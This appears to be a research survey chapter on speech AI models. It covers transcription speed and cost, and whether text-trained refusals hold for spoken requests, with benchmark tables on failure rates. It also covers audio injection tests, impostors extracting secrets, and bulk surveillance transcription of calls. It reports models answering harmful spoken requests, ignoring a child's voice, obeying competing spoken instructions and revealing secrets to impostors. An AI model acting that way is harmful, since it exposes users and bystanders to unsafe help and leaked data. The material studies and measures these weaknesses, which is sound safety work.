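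The one-point gain on longer recordings slightly understates the benefit of a larger model, because the released version of Mini had preference training and Small did not. Without that training, Mini scored 83.5%, three points below Small, but even this gap is minor compared with the gains on factual questions.

Since the two models share an encoder design and transcribe English almost equally well, speech recognition errors can explain only a small part of Mini's wrong answers. The smaller language model has less knowledge stored and makes more mistakes in multi-step problems. Both tests are from 2025, though, and a small model from 2026 would probably do better, as Granite's did in transcription.

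### Measuring speed

The usual measure of transcription speed is the inverse real-time factor:

RTFx = duration of the audio / time taken to transcribe it

An RTFx of 100 means a system transcribes 100 minutes of audio in one minute. Srivastav and colleagues ran every open model on an NVIDIA A100 processor with 80 GB of memory. Voxtral Small has an RTFx of 54.1, so it would need about 18.5 hours to transcribe 1,000 hours of audio on one such processor. Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 has an RTFx of 3,390 and would need about 18 minutes.

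| Model | Decoder | WER, short English (%) | RTFx | Time for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastConformer CTC Large | CTC | 8.96 | 6,400 | 9 minutes |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05 | 3,390 | 18 minutes |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40 | 2,730 | 22 minutes |
| Cohere Transcribe | Dedicated Transformer | 5.42 | 525 | 1.9 hours |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 5.63 | 418 | 2.4 hours |
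| Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Language model | 5.52 | 280 | 3.6 hours |
| Granite Speech 3.3 2B | Language model | 6.00 | 271 | 3.7 hours |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | Language model | 5.76 | 148 | 6.8 hours |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | Language model | 5.76 | 145 | 6.9 hours |
| Voxtral Small 24B | Language model | 6.62 | 54.1 | 18.5 hours |

Model size alone doesn't predict these speeds well. Qwen3 ASR is as slow as a Granite model almost five times its size, and the 1B Granite is hardly faster than the older 2B one.

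The leaderboard also processes clips in batches of up to 64, or fewer when memory runs out, which further disadvantages large models. A single user waiting for one answer does not benefit from batching. The speeds in the table come from clips of up to 30 seconds, and speeds can be very different on long recordings. Canary Qwen's RTFx drops to 16.1 on long English recordings, so it would need 62 hours to process the archive instead of 2.4, while Parakeet CTC 1.1B's RTFx stays at about 2,800.

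### Why some decoders are so much faster

The fastest models in the table use CTC, short for connectionist temporal classification. A CTC decoder picks a letter, a piece of a word or a "blank" for every encoder vector at the same time. Eight vectors might yield *h, h, e, l, blank, l, o, o*. Software then merges neighbouring repeats and removes the blanks, which leaves "hello". The blank between the two *l*s keeps them from merging.

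A language-model decoder generates a transcript one token at a time, because each token depends on the tokens before it. A transcript of 40 tokens therefore takes about 40 passes through the language model. In Voxtral Small, each pass uses all 22.9 billion of the language model's parameters, which the processor must fetch from memory every time. Clips in the same batch can share a pass, which is why bulk processing helps so much.

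Transducers are a compromise. They also generate text in order, but a small network tracks the text so far, so each step takes little compute. The token-and-duration transducer (TDT) in Parakeet also predicts how many encoder vectors it can skip before the next token, which reduces the number of steps.

Meta offers a 7B version of Omnilingual ASR with each type of decoder, which allows a fairly close comparison. On the five European languages of the leaderboard, the version that writes token by token has a WER of 4.39% and an RTFx of 21.2. The CTC version is seven times as fast, with an RTFx of 155, but its WER is 5.84%. CTC is less accurate because it predicts each piece of text independently of the rest, so it can produce a sequence that sounds right but makes no sense. On the short English track, the best CTC model ranked only 34th, while the best transducer ranked tenth.

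The encoder affects speed too. Among models with Transformer or language-model decoders, those with Conformer encoders averaged an RTFx of 758, and those with Whisper encoders averaged 201, probably partly because Whisper pads short clips.

### What developers charge

The table shows the cost of transcribing 10,000 hours (600,000 minutes) of audio, roughly what a call centre with 50 people on the phone for four hours a day produces in 50 working days. The Voxtral prices come from Mistral, and the OpenAI prices come from OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* and *Flagship models*. For the other three developers, the table uses the prices Artificial Analysis listed in late November. The WERs, in per cent, are also from Artificial Analysis and apply to finished recordings.

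| Developer | Tier | WER | Price per minute | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 2.2 | $0.0035 | $2,100 |
| Mistral | Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 2.1 | $0.0040 | $2,400 |
| Mistral | Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3 (live) | – | $0.0080 | $4,800 |
| OpenAI | GPT Transcribe | 3.3 | $0.0045 | $2,700 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Live-Transcribe (live) | – | $0.0170 | $10,200 |
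| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal reasoning | 3.4 | $0.0011 | $660 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 2.9 | $0.0042 | $2,500 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 3.6 | $0.0077 | $4,630 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 2.8 | $0.0182 | $10,890 |
| AssemblyAI | Universal | 3.8 | $0.0025 | $1,500 |
| AssemblyAI | Universal-3.5 Pro | 3.0 | $0.0035 | $2,100 |
| Speechmatics | Standard | 5.1 | $0.0075 | $4,500 |
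| Speechmatics | Enhanced | 4.0 | $0.0125 | $7,500 |

Mistral's December post gives a lower price for Mini, $0.003, which would make its total $1,800.

At 150 words a minute, 10,000 hours of speech contain about 90 million words, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in word error rate amounts to 90,000 errors. Moving from Voxtral Mini to Small costs an extra $300, or about a third of a cent per error avoided. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, both on high reasoning, costs about nine cents per error avoided. These estimates favor the larger models because they assume the measured differences are real. In a benchmark of about eight hours, 0.1 points is only about 70 words, which could be due to chance.

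Live transcription raises the price more than a higher tier does. Mistral charges over twice as much for its live model as for Mini on finished recordings, and OpenAI charges nearly four times as much. A provider can process finished recordings in large batches when it has spare capacity, but a live call occupies part of a machine until it ends.

Computation seems to be a small part of these prices. On the leaderboard's hardware, Voxtral Small would need 185 processor-hours to process the 10,000 hours. Assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour, that would cost $370, compared with $6 for Parakeet. Customers who run an open-weight model themselves also pay for engineers and for machines that sit idle at night, so they save money only if their workloads are large and steady.

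A model that holds a conversation costs about ten times as much as one that transcribes. OpenAI charges for GPT-Realtime-2.1 by the token, counting one token for every 100 milliseconds of the user's speech and one for every 50 milliseconds of the model's. At $32 per million input audio tokens and $64 per million output audio tokens, a minute of the user's speech costs 1.9 cents and a minute of the model's speech costs 7.7 cents.

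The model also processes the whole conversation again before each reply. In a ten-minute conversation with 40 exchanges and equal speaking time, this adds about 175,000 tokens. OpenAI normally recognises the repeated material and charges only $0.40 per million tokens for it, or seven cents in total. Without that discount, the repetition would cost $5.60, almost twelve times as much as the rest of the conversation. An app that edits earlier messages can lose the discount by accident.

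| System | Ten-minute conversation | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | $0.20 | $12,200 |
| Mistral voice agent with Mistral Small 4 | $0.40 | $24,000 |
| GPT-Live-1.1, without the second model | $0.50 | $30,000 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | $0.55 | $33,000 |
| Mistral voice agent with a larger model | $0.80 | $48,000 |

The GPT-Realtime figures assume the full discount and leave out written instructions. The higher Mistral price, $0.08 per minute, comes from a directory of Mistral products. OpenAI warns that its mini model is worse at following instructions and calling tools, and advises developers to get an application working with the full model before trying the mini. This is sensible for a booking service, where a failed tool call means a missed appointment.

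### Models small enough for a phone

A phone has far less memory than a data-centre processor, and its apps share that memory. Parakeet's 0.6 billion parameters take up 1.2 GB at two bytes each, which fits on a recent phone. Voxtral Mini takes up 9.5 GB, which is too much for most phones, even though Mistral built the model on Ministral 3B, a text model meant for small devices.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, so a larger model can fit in the same memory. At four bits per parameter, Voxtral Mini would take up about 2.4 GB and Voxtral Small about 12 GB, plus working memory. The model page for Voxtral Small links to 15 quantised versions. Rounding the parameters loses some accuracy, and the published error rates are for the unquantised versions.

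Speed is less of an obstacle than it appears from the leaderboard. Live transcription needs an RTFx of only a little over 1, because the words arrive no faster than the user speaks. Parakeet's 3,390 is far above that, but it was measured on an A100 processing dozens of clips at once, so it is a poor guide to speed on a phone processing one.

For dictation, a phone-sized model loses almost no accuracy. Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 has a lower WER on short English clips than Voxtral Small, which is 40 times its size. A voice assistant that runs entirely on the phone loses much more accuracy, since Voxtral Mini got over half of the spoken exam questions wrong. Running either on the phone means the recording never has to leave the device and there is no charge per minute. Organisations can also keep confidential recordings in-house by running models on their own servers, and Mistral offers its transcription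 models for private installations that comply with European data protection and American health-privacy law.

An app can also transcribe the user's speech on the phone itself and send only the text to a large model. At GPT-Realtime-2.1's prices, a minute of speech costs 1.9 cents as audio but less than a tenth of a cent as text. This design is a cascade, so the large model never receives the speaker's tone of voice.

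### Paying for the large model only when needed

Delegation to a second model is another way to avoid paying for size all the time. GPT-Live-1 has a fixed price for the voice model, and the developer pays for the second model separately. OpenAI gives this formula:

Total cost = (seconds of conversation / 60) × price per minute + cost of the second model and its tools

At $0.05 per minute, the voice charge for a 90-second call is 7.5 cents. If the second model and its tools cost 2 cents, the total is 9.5 cents. The voice charge continues during silences and while the caller waits for the second model, so a slow second model raises the total even if its tokens are cheap.

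The larger second model can therefore be the cheaper choice. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. For a request that involves reading 5,000 tokens and writing 1,000, Astra costs 10 cents and Sol 2 cents. The 8-cent difference is the price of 96 seconds of conversation, so Astra is cheaper overall if it shortens the call by more than that.

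A larger model can also be worth its higher price because it fails less often. In the customer-service test on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of tasks with Astra and 59.3% with Sol. With the token counts above, Astra would add $8 to the cost of 100 calls and complete about 15 more of them, which is about 53 cents per additional success. Most businesses would pay more than that for an employee to deal with a failed call. If each task took ten times as many tokens, each additional success would cost over $5, and the choice would be less obvious. OpenAI recommends comparing models by cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts and retries.

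On spoken logic puzzles, the same upgrade raised the score by only 1.1 points, which would rarely justify the price. The best choice therefore depends on the request. OpenAI suggests a small model such as Luna for scheduling and order updates, and Astra for complex complaints. Luna's tokens cost a hundredth as much as Astra's, so a business that can reliably sort its calls would save nearly all of Astra's cost on simple calls.

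The weak point is sorting questions between the two models. If the voice model answers a hard question itself, as GPT-Live-1 may have done with some of the puzzles, the money spent on a better second model is wasted.

If the second model spends 20 minutes writing software, keeping the voice session open adds $1.00 to the bill, or $0.40 at OpenAI's standby rate of $0.02 per minute. For long tasks like this, OpenAI advises developers to save the conversation, close the session and start a new one when the result is ready. The second model keeps working while the session is closed, so the user doesn't pay for voice during the wait.

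## Does safety training given in text hold when the request is spoken?

The leading commercial models and the better open-weight ones mostly keep the refusals they learned from text when requests are spoken plainly. Weaker models can become much less likely to refuse. Typhoon-audio failed to refuse 56% of harmful requests in writing and 84% of the same requests in a neutral voice. Even strong models become unreliable when the danger depends on who is speaking or listening, which the words alone do not reveal.

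### The same request, written and spoken

The basic experiment is to give a model the same disallowed request in writing and in plain speech, then compare the answers. A request is disallowed if the developer's content policy forbids the model to fulfil it, such as a request for instructions for committing a crime. This experiment measures the modality gap in what the model refuses, whereas the spoken exam questions measured the gap in what it could do.

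The not-unsafe score is the share of test responses that do not break the developer's content policy:

Not-unsafe score = responses that keep to the policy / all responses

If a model gives 14 policy-breaking answers to 200 requests, its safety score is 186/200, or 0.93. It could score 1.0 by refusing everything, so a test also needs harmless requests. OpenAI's "not over-refuse" score is the share of harmless requests, such as a question about storing bleach safely, that the model does not refuse. This score is especially useful for speech, where a model that often mishears requests may seem safe only because it refuses the ones it cannot make out.

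OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, contains an early version of the experiment. It gives one set of scores in the main text and another in an appendix.

| Score | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe, main text | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not over-refuse, main text | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Not unsafe, appendix | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Not over-refuse, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

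OpenAI concluded that the safety training for GPT-4o's text output had carried over to audio. The appendix to the system card supports this, with spoken scores of at least 0.98 in all six categories of severe content. The main comparison is less clear, because unsafe responses rose from 5 in every 100 for text to 7 for speech. OpenAI does not explain why the two sets of scores differ. It also does not give the number of requests, which matters because a two-point difference would often arise by chance with 200 requests per condition but almost never with 5,000.

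OpenAI made the spoken requests by running existing written tests through its own speech synthesiser, then used a text classifier to grade transcripts of the spoken answers. Synthesising the requests keeps their wording identical to the written tests, but OpenAI acknowledges that they may not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping talk of real use. In a separate check, OpenAI found no difference in refusals across 27 English voices from a wide range of countries. However, its testers and later researchers found that altered or unusual delivery can lower refusal rates.

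### Why refusals might carry over, and why they might not

Safety training given in text may transfer to speech because, once speech has passed through the adapter, the language model processes it in the same layers as text. If a spoken request and its written version produce similar activity in those layers, a refusal learned from the written request should also apply to the spoken one.

But the adapter is also a reason to doubt that safety training holds for speech. Developers train it mainly so that the model can transcribe speech and answer questions about it, and they teach refusals mostly with written examples. Spoken requests may therefore produce activity inside the model that the refusal training never covered. Speech also conveys information about the speaker's age, mood and surroundings that written examples lack.

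The best evidence for shared layers comes from Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They gave five open models 588 harmful requests in a synthetic voice. Each had a harmless counterpart on the same subject, so a request to write malware came with a question about how security teams contain it. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusing from the first token of its answer:

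G = log (probability of a refusing opener / probability of a complying opener)

Qwen2.5-Omni's average G on harmful requests was 6.85, which corresponds to a refusing opener such as "I'm sorry" being about 940 times as likely as a complying one such as "Sure".

Foo and Lee then identified how the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, and cancelled this difference at one point in the network at a time. Cancelling it where speech enters the language model changed G by only 0.01, but cancelling it in a middle layer lowered G by 7.10, which made the two kinds of opener about equally likely. The other four models also showed their largest effects in the middle or late layers of the language model. In a small check on Qwen2.5-Omni, blanking the encoder's output lowered G by 4.7, so that model was still using the audio.

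The researchers also derived the harmful-harmless difference from written requests alone. When Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech, cancelling this text-derived difference had 99% of the effect of cancelling the speech-derived one. When the model processed text, cancelling the speech-derived difference had 73% of the effect of cancelling the text-derived one. The model therefore seems to use largely the same internal signal to refuse written and spoken requests.

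Some of the effect may come from phrasing, because the harmful requests were worded naturally while the harmless ones followed templates. When Foo and Lee found the difference using naturally worded harmless requests, the effect in the middle layer shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, though it was still far larger than in an early layer. G is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, because similar changes in it altered most of one model's answers and none of another's.

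The recordings were word-for-word readings of written prompts, so the model may have formed an internal transcript and refused on that basis. This would fit Billa's finding that transcript words appear in a model's internal layers. If so, safety training should transfer to speech most reliably when the model recognises every word, and should fail to transfer for anything that only the voice conveys.

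The overlap is also incomplete. Foo and Lee derived one version of the difference from writing and another from speech, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.76, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Similar internal activity doesn't guarantee the same answer, either. In one reasoning question examined in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), the correct answer had a final probability of 0.90 for written input and 0.22 for spoken input. In another question, the correct answer was more probable with spoken input.

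Inherited refusals may also be easy to lose. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) argues that these models get their refusals from text safety training that audio examples do not reinforce, and that further training on harmless material can weaken them. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own recordings would therefore need to repeat the safety tests, even if it did not change the model's policy.

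### Independent tests

*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on fairness, privacy, safety and other subjects, using more than 4,420 recordings. The safety part has 300 prompts asking for help with illegal activities, and 100 prompts each for business, finance and healthcare. All are synthetic speech with emotional delivery. GPT-4o and Qwen3 graded each answer from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (full refusal), and the team converted the grades into a "defence success rate". The table shows some of the rates for illegal activities, in per cent.

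| Model | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| SALMONN | 77.1 | 89.4 |
| OpenS2S | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Step-Audio2 | 69.0 | 99.6 |

Most models refused nearly every spoken prompt. The safety results include no written version of the same prompts, so they don't show whether safety training in text carried over to speech. Li and colleagues warn that the open models' scores may be too high, since these models sometimes fail to recognise the audio.

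Two other studies include written versions of the requests. The Typhoon-audio figures come from *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), which also tested Qwen2-Audio. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 8,708 items in English and Chinese, covering 20 kinds of explicit harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model did not refuse. The rows from Kimi-Audio down are the English results from *VoxSafeBench* with clean synthetic speech.

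| Model | Text | Plain speech |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoon-audio | 56.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| MiMo-Audio | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.5 | 7.9 |

The two Gemini models refused spoken requests more often than written ones, so speech does not always make refusal less likely. The result was less favourable in Chinese, where Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 15.3% of spoken requests with varied voices and some background sound, compared with 10.9% of written requests.

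*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used real voices. For the full collection, 52 researchers recorded harmful or stereotyped statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The published part has 3,414 entries and 26 voices. GPT-5.5 sorted the models' answers into four classes. "Controversial" answers are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, and "safe by accident" answers are harmless only because the model misunderstood. All columns are percentages, and the last is 100 minus the sum of the other three.

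| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident | Understood and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 5.4 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9 | 13.6 | 3.5 | 72.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 62.3 |
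| Voxtral | 21.9 | 18.4 | 0.8 | 58.9 |

In most of the open models, unsafe and controversial answers were least common with text alone, more common when the input also included audio without speech, and most common when the harmful part was spoken. When it was spoken, the two together made up 10% to 44% of answers, depending on the model. The share of unsafe answers was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages.

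These rates reflect more than the difference between speech and text, because the spoken version also split the request into two parts. Participants spoke the harmful content but typed a follow-up question. About 31% of the entries concern stereotypes, such as a claim that women are less logical than men, and these produced the most controversial answers.

*SpeechJBB* (2026) found that models complied with harmful requests an average of 16.39% of the time when the requests were ordinary speech in a single language. Gemini, Gemma 3n and GPT refused most reliably, while Flamingo and Voxtral were noticeably less reliable.

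### Why some gaps are small and others large

Safety depends more on the model than on whether the request is spoken or written. Voxtral did badly in both RedVox and *SpeechJBB*, and Foo and Lee found that its small version refused only 60% of their harmful spoken requests, while Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them. Models also differ in whether speech or text produces more toxic answers. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to spoken prompts and Qwen2 gave more to written ones, though neither difference was large.

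The gap in refusals between written and spoken requests can look small or large depending on how a study reports it. Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate fell only from 99% to 93%, but the number of requests it failed to refuse rose sevenfold. Typhoon-audio's refusal rate fell 28 points, but its failures rose by only half because it had refused so few written requests. For a developer with millions of users, the number of failures matters more than the refusal rate.

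Safety training with audio may explain some of the differences between models. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on varied voices and taught it to refuse some requests specific to sound, such as identifying a person by voice. Correct refusals of that request rose from 83% in an early version to 98% at release. Outsiders cannot check this explanation for most other models. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety tests in only 11.

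The choice of recordings also affects the results. Wang and colleagues removed every synthetic clip that Whisper transcribed with a word error rate above 5%, including 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English. This keeps poor recordings from distorting the results, but it also removes speech that models are likely to mishear. Real voices do not necessarily widen the gap. Savoldi and colleagues compared native and non-native English speakers and found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference for five of the eight models. The clearest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more answers that were safe by accident.

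Scores from different graders can differ by more than the gap they are supposed to measure. In AudioTrust, Step-Audio2's answers on illegal activities scored 69.0% when graded by GPT-4o and 99.6% when graded by Qwen3. The paper reports that human experts agreed with its automated results more than 97% of the time, but two scores 31 points apart for the same answers cannot both be accurate.

Counting misunderstandings as refusals can also change how models rank. GPT-realtime-2 had the fewest unsafe answers in RedVox, but Qwen3-Omni more often understood the request and responded safely. A misunderstanding offers less protection than a refusal because a user who repeats the request more clearly might get a different answer.

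Many graders work from transcripts, which adds another source of error. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Whisper made noticeably more transcription errors on unsafe dialogue about self-harm than on dialogue about most other unsafe subjects. A grader that uses only the transcript may therefore misjudge some conversations about self-harm, where mistakes are especially serious.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares six kinds, including physical, financial and sexual harm, and finds that, depending on the kind, a model's rate of unsafe answers to spoken requests can be well above or below its overall rate. Two tests that include these kinds in different proportions could therefore give the same model very different scores.

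The gap between text and speech is especially wide for passwords and account numbers. When Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format, check or save such details, Gemini 3 Pro revealed them in 24% of written cases and 78% of cases with clean speech, even though it refused harmful requests more often in speech. Some of these disclosures would be ordinary service, since a telephone agent often has to read a number back to the caller, but that is equally true of the written requests and so doesn't explain why the rate more than tripled.

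### When the danger is in the voice

Text safety training helps least when the words are harmless and only the voice gives a reason for caution. One example from Wang and colleagues is a question about using a power drill, which is reasonable from an adult but calls for a different answer if the speaker is a young child. GPT-4o Audio gave direct instructions in every test with a child's voice.

The researchers tested whether models failed to notice that the speaker was a child, or noticed and answered as usual. They asked each model directly whether the speaker was a child, and separately gave it the original request with a written note saying "The speaker is a child". The table shows results for Gemini 3 Pro, in per cent. To "act on" a cue, a model had to mention it and then warn the user, redirect them or decline.

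| Cue | Recognised when asked | Acted on when heard | Acted on when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Child in the background | 84.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 |
| Slurred speech | 92.5 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| Angry speech | 64.3 | 16.3 | 32.0 |

Gemini usually recognised a child's voice, and it usually gave the right answer when text said the speaker was a child, but it acted on the voice alone in only 39.5% of cases. Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90.0% of the time but acted on it only 0.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this the "speech grounding gap". It fits the idea that safety training transfers through the words, because the models can apply the rule to written information but often fail to apply it to information that arrives only as sound.

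A written note helped much less when the speaker was angry. Wang and colleagues expect a model to calm an angry speaker who asks how to use a freshly sharpened kitchen knife. Gemini mostly didn't do this, even when the note described the speaker as agitated, so it may not have learned such a rule. The rule is also debatable, since an irritated cook may just want to know how to hold the knife.

The scoring may understate how careful the models are, since a cautious answer gets no credit unless it mentions the cue. But the test was also easier than a real conversation, because every prompt included a reminder that the speaker and surroundings might matter. Most of the voices were synthetic, but when three adults recorded some of the scripts, including those with angry speech and a child in the background, the average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points.

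### Whose words are instructions?

In a text chat, software labels each message as coming from the developer, the user or another source, and developers can train a model to give these sources different authority. A microphone picks up the user, a colleague at the next desk and a television in a single unlabeled stream of sound, so the model has to decide whose words are instructions. If a user plays a voicemail that says "cancel Thursday's appointment" and asks for a summary, the model should report the sentence, but it should cancel the appointment if the user says the same words.

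Speech models can make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. In Agora's tests, GPT-Live sometimes answered people who were not talking to it. This is a nuisance in a conversation, but it could do damage if the model can also send messages or change bookings.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models cope with unwanted material in a recording: GPT-4o, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal. In each test, the model received a question and a recording to which the researchers had added a misleading background sound, a competing instruction, prejudiced remarks or a false standard for rating the recording.

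For background sounds and competing instructions, the score was the share of attempts that failed to mislead the model. For prejudiced remarks, the researchers rated answers with and without the added material and calculated:

Context robustness = 1 / (1 + change in average rating + change in the spread of ratings)

A score of 1 means the remarks changed nothing. For false standards, a third score measured how much the added material shifted the model's ratings of emotion or sound quality.

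No model was robust in all four situations. On competing instructions, the best and worst models were more than 90 points apart. One model almost completely resisted prejudiced remarks but was among the worst at ignoring competing instructions. Robustness tended to be lower in models that were better at following instructions in general and higher in those with stronger safety training. With only five models, these correlations are suggestive at best.

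The results on competing instructions also reflect what developers want from these products. Mistral, for example, trained Voxtral to answer spoken questions. Hou and colleagues put the user's question in writing and a competing question in the recording, so a model with such training had two plausible requests to answer. The competing question was often as harmless as the user's. Refusal training helps little in such cases, because neither question is harmful and the model must work out who is entitled to ask.

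Telling speakers apart would help, but current models do this poorly. Wang and colleagues also tested models with human recordings in which a person shares a secret, and then either the same person or an impostor asks for it. Gemini 3 Pro did best, deciding correctly in 77.2% of English cases, but it still told impostors the secret about 36% of the time. Most of the open models were right about half the time, no better than chance.

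Privacy rules make it harder to teach a model to recognise its user by voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, which protects strangers in a recording. Checking whether the current speaker is the one who started the conversation does not require a name, but it depends on the same vocal features. A developer therefore has to teach the model to use those features to recognise its user without revealing anyone's identity.

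## Which misuses does speech input make easier?

Speech input makes it much cheaper to search other people's conversations and to commit fraud by voice. It also lets anyone with a recording ask a general-purpose model about the speaker's age, accent or income, although many of the answers are wrong. The person harmed is usually someone other than the user, such as an employee on a recorded line, a prisoner's relative or someone who answers a stranger's call.

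### Searching a million hours of speech

Governments and companies recorded calls in bulk long before these models existed, but people had to listen to the recordings. Listening to one million hours of audio once would take 500 people a year, at 2,000 working hours each. The table shows how long the same audio would take on one NVIDIA A100 processor, at the speeds Srivastav and colleagues measured on long English recordings.

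| Model | WER, long English (%) | RTFx | Time for one million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet CTC 0.6B | 13.7 | 4,383 | 9.5 days |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 10.7 | 1,000 | 42 days |
| Cohere Transcribe | 9.73 | 418 | 100 days |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 11.0 | 148 | 282 days |
| Whisper Large v3 | 11.2 | 68.6 | 1.7 years |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 11.2 | 16.1 | 7.1 years |

The work is easy to split, so 100 processors running Parakeet TDT would finish in ten hours. Renting them at $2 per processor-hour would cost about $2,000. Roughly one word in ten would be wrong, but a search for a name or subject can still work because people usually mention it more than once.

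The largest documented archive belongs to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. It reports that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects, and that after it began using Microsoft's cloud in 2022, it could store the calls of millions. Several sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasted three minutes, transcribing that many calls as they arrived would take about 730 A100 processors running Whisper Large v3, which a state could easily afford.

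According to an Israeli intelligence officer cited in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), the army transcribes and translates intercepted calls on this cloud, then searches the text for terms and patterns. Three sources in the +972 investigation said the archive had helped to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. One officer said that when the army wants to arrest someone but doesn't have a good enough reason, it looks for one in the archive.

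Mistakes in the text can be deadly in this setting. Mednick and colleagues also report that an officer had seen targeting errors caused by wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, although the army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check the translations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the army decided to develop its own language model partly because existing ones could process only standard Arabic, not spoken dialects.

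Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and the army denied that Microsoft stored or processed its data. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the company ended the unit's access to the technology behind the system in September 2025. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplies other products to the Israeli defence ministry. Although a cloud provider can withdraw storage and computing in this way, no one can withdraw an open-weight recogniser that an agency runs on its own machines.

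### From keywords to questions

Each generation of speech tools has given United States prisons new ways to monitor telephone calls. Correctional News' *Digital Call Manager* (2006) describes a product from the telephone company Securus that searched recorded calls for words chosen by prison staff. In 2017 another company, LeoTech, began selling Verus, which used Amazon's transcription service to flag keywords. During the pandemic, at least three states used Verus to find mentions of coronavirus, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Prison telephone companies have since made such monitoring a default part of their service, so prisons now get it without having to decide to buy it.

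A language model can search calls for a subject, while a keyword search misses callers who use a different word and flags callers who use the keyword innocently. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* reports that Securus developed one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons and is testing a broader one at sites it will not name. Scripps News quotes the company's president as saying the tool could spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

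That is much harder than finding a word, and even an accurate model would raise many false alarms. Suppose one call in 10,000 concerns a real plan, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag about 100 harmless calls for each call about a real plan. Staff would have to listen to all of them, and each involves a person outside the prison as well as a prisoner.

According to Pullen (2025), Securus has faced lawsuits for recording prisoners' confidential calls with their lawyers, and defence lawyers found the recordings among documents from the prosecution. Investigators should never receive such calls. A searchable archive makes the problem worse, because a prosecutor can search the calls instead of listening through hours of recordings.

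Federal agencies want similar tools for wiretaps. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) describes a planned system for investigators at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The system's assistant would transcribe, translate and summarise recordings, and answer questions in plain English about billions of communication records. The system must log every use, which would help an auditor find abuse afterwards. The Department of Homeland Security's separate project to summarise translated wiretaps with a language model is not yet in use.

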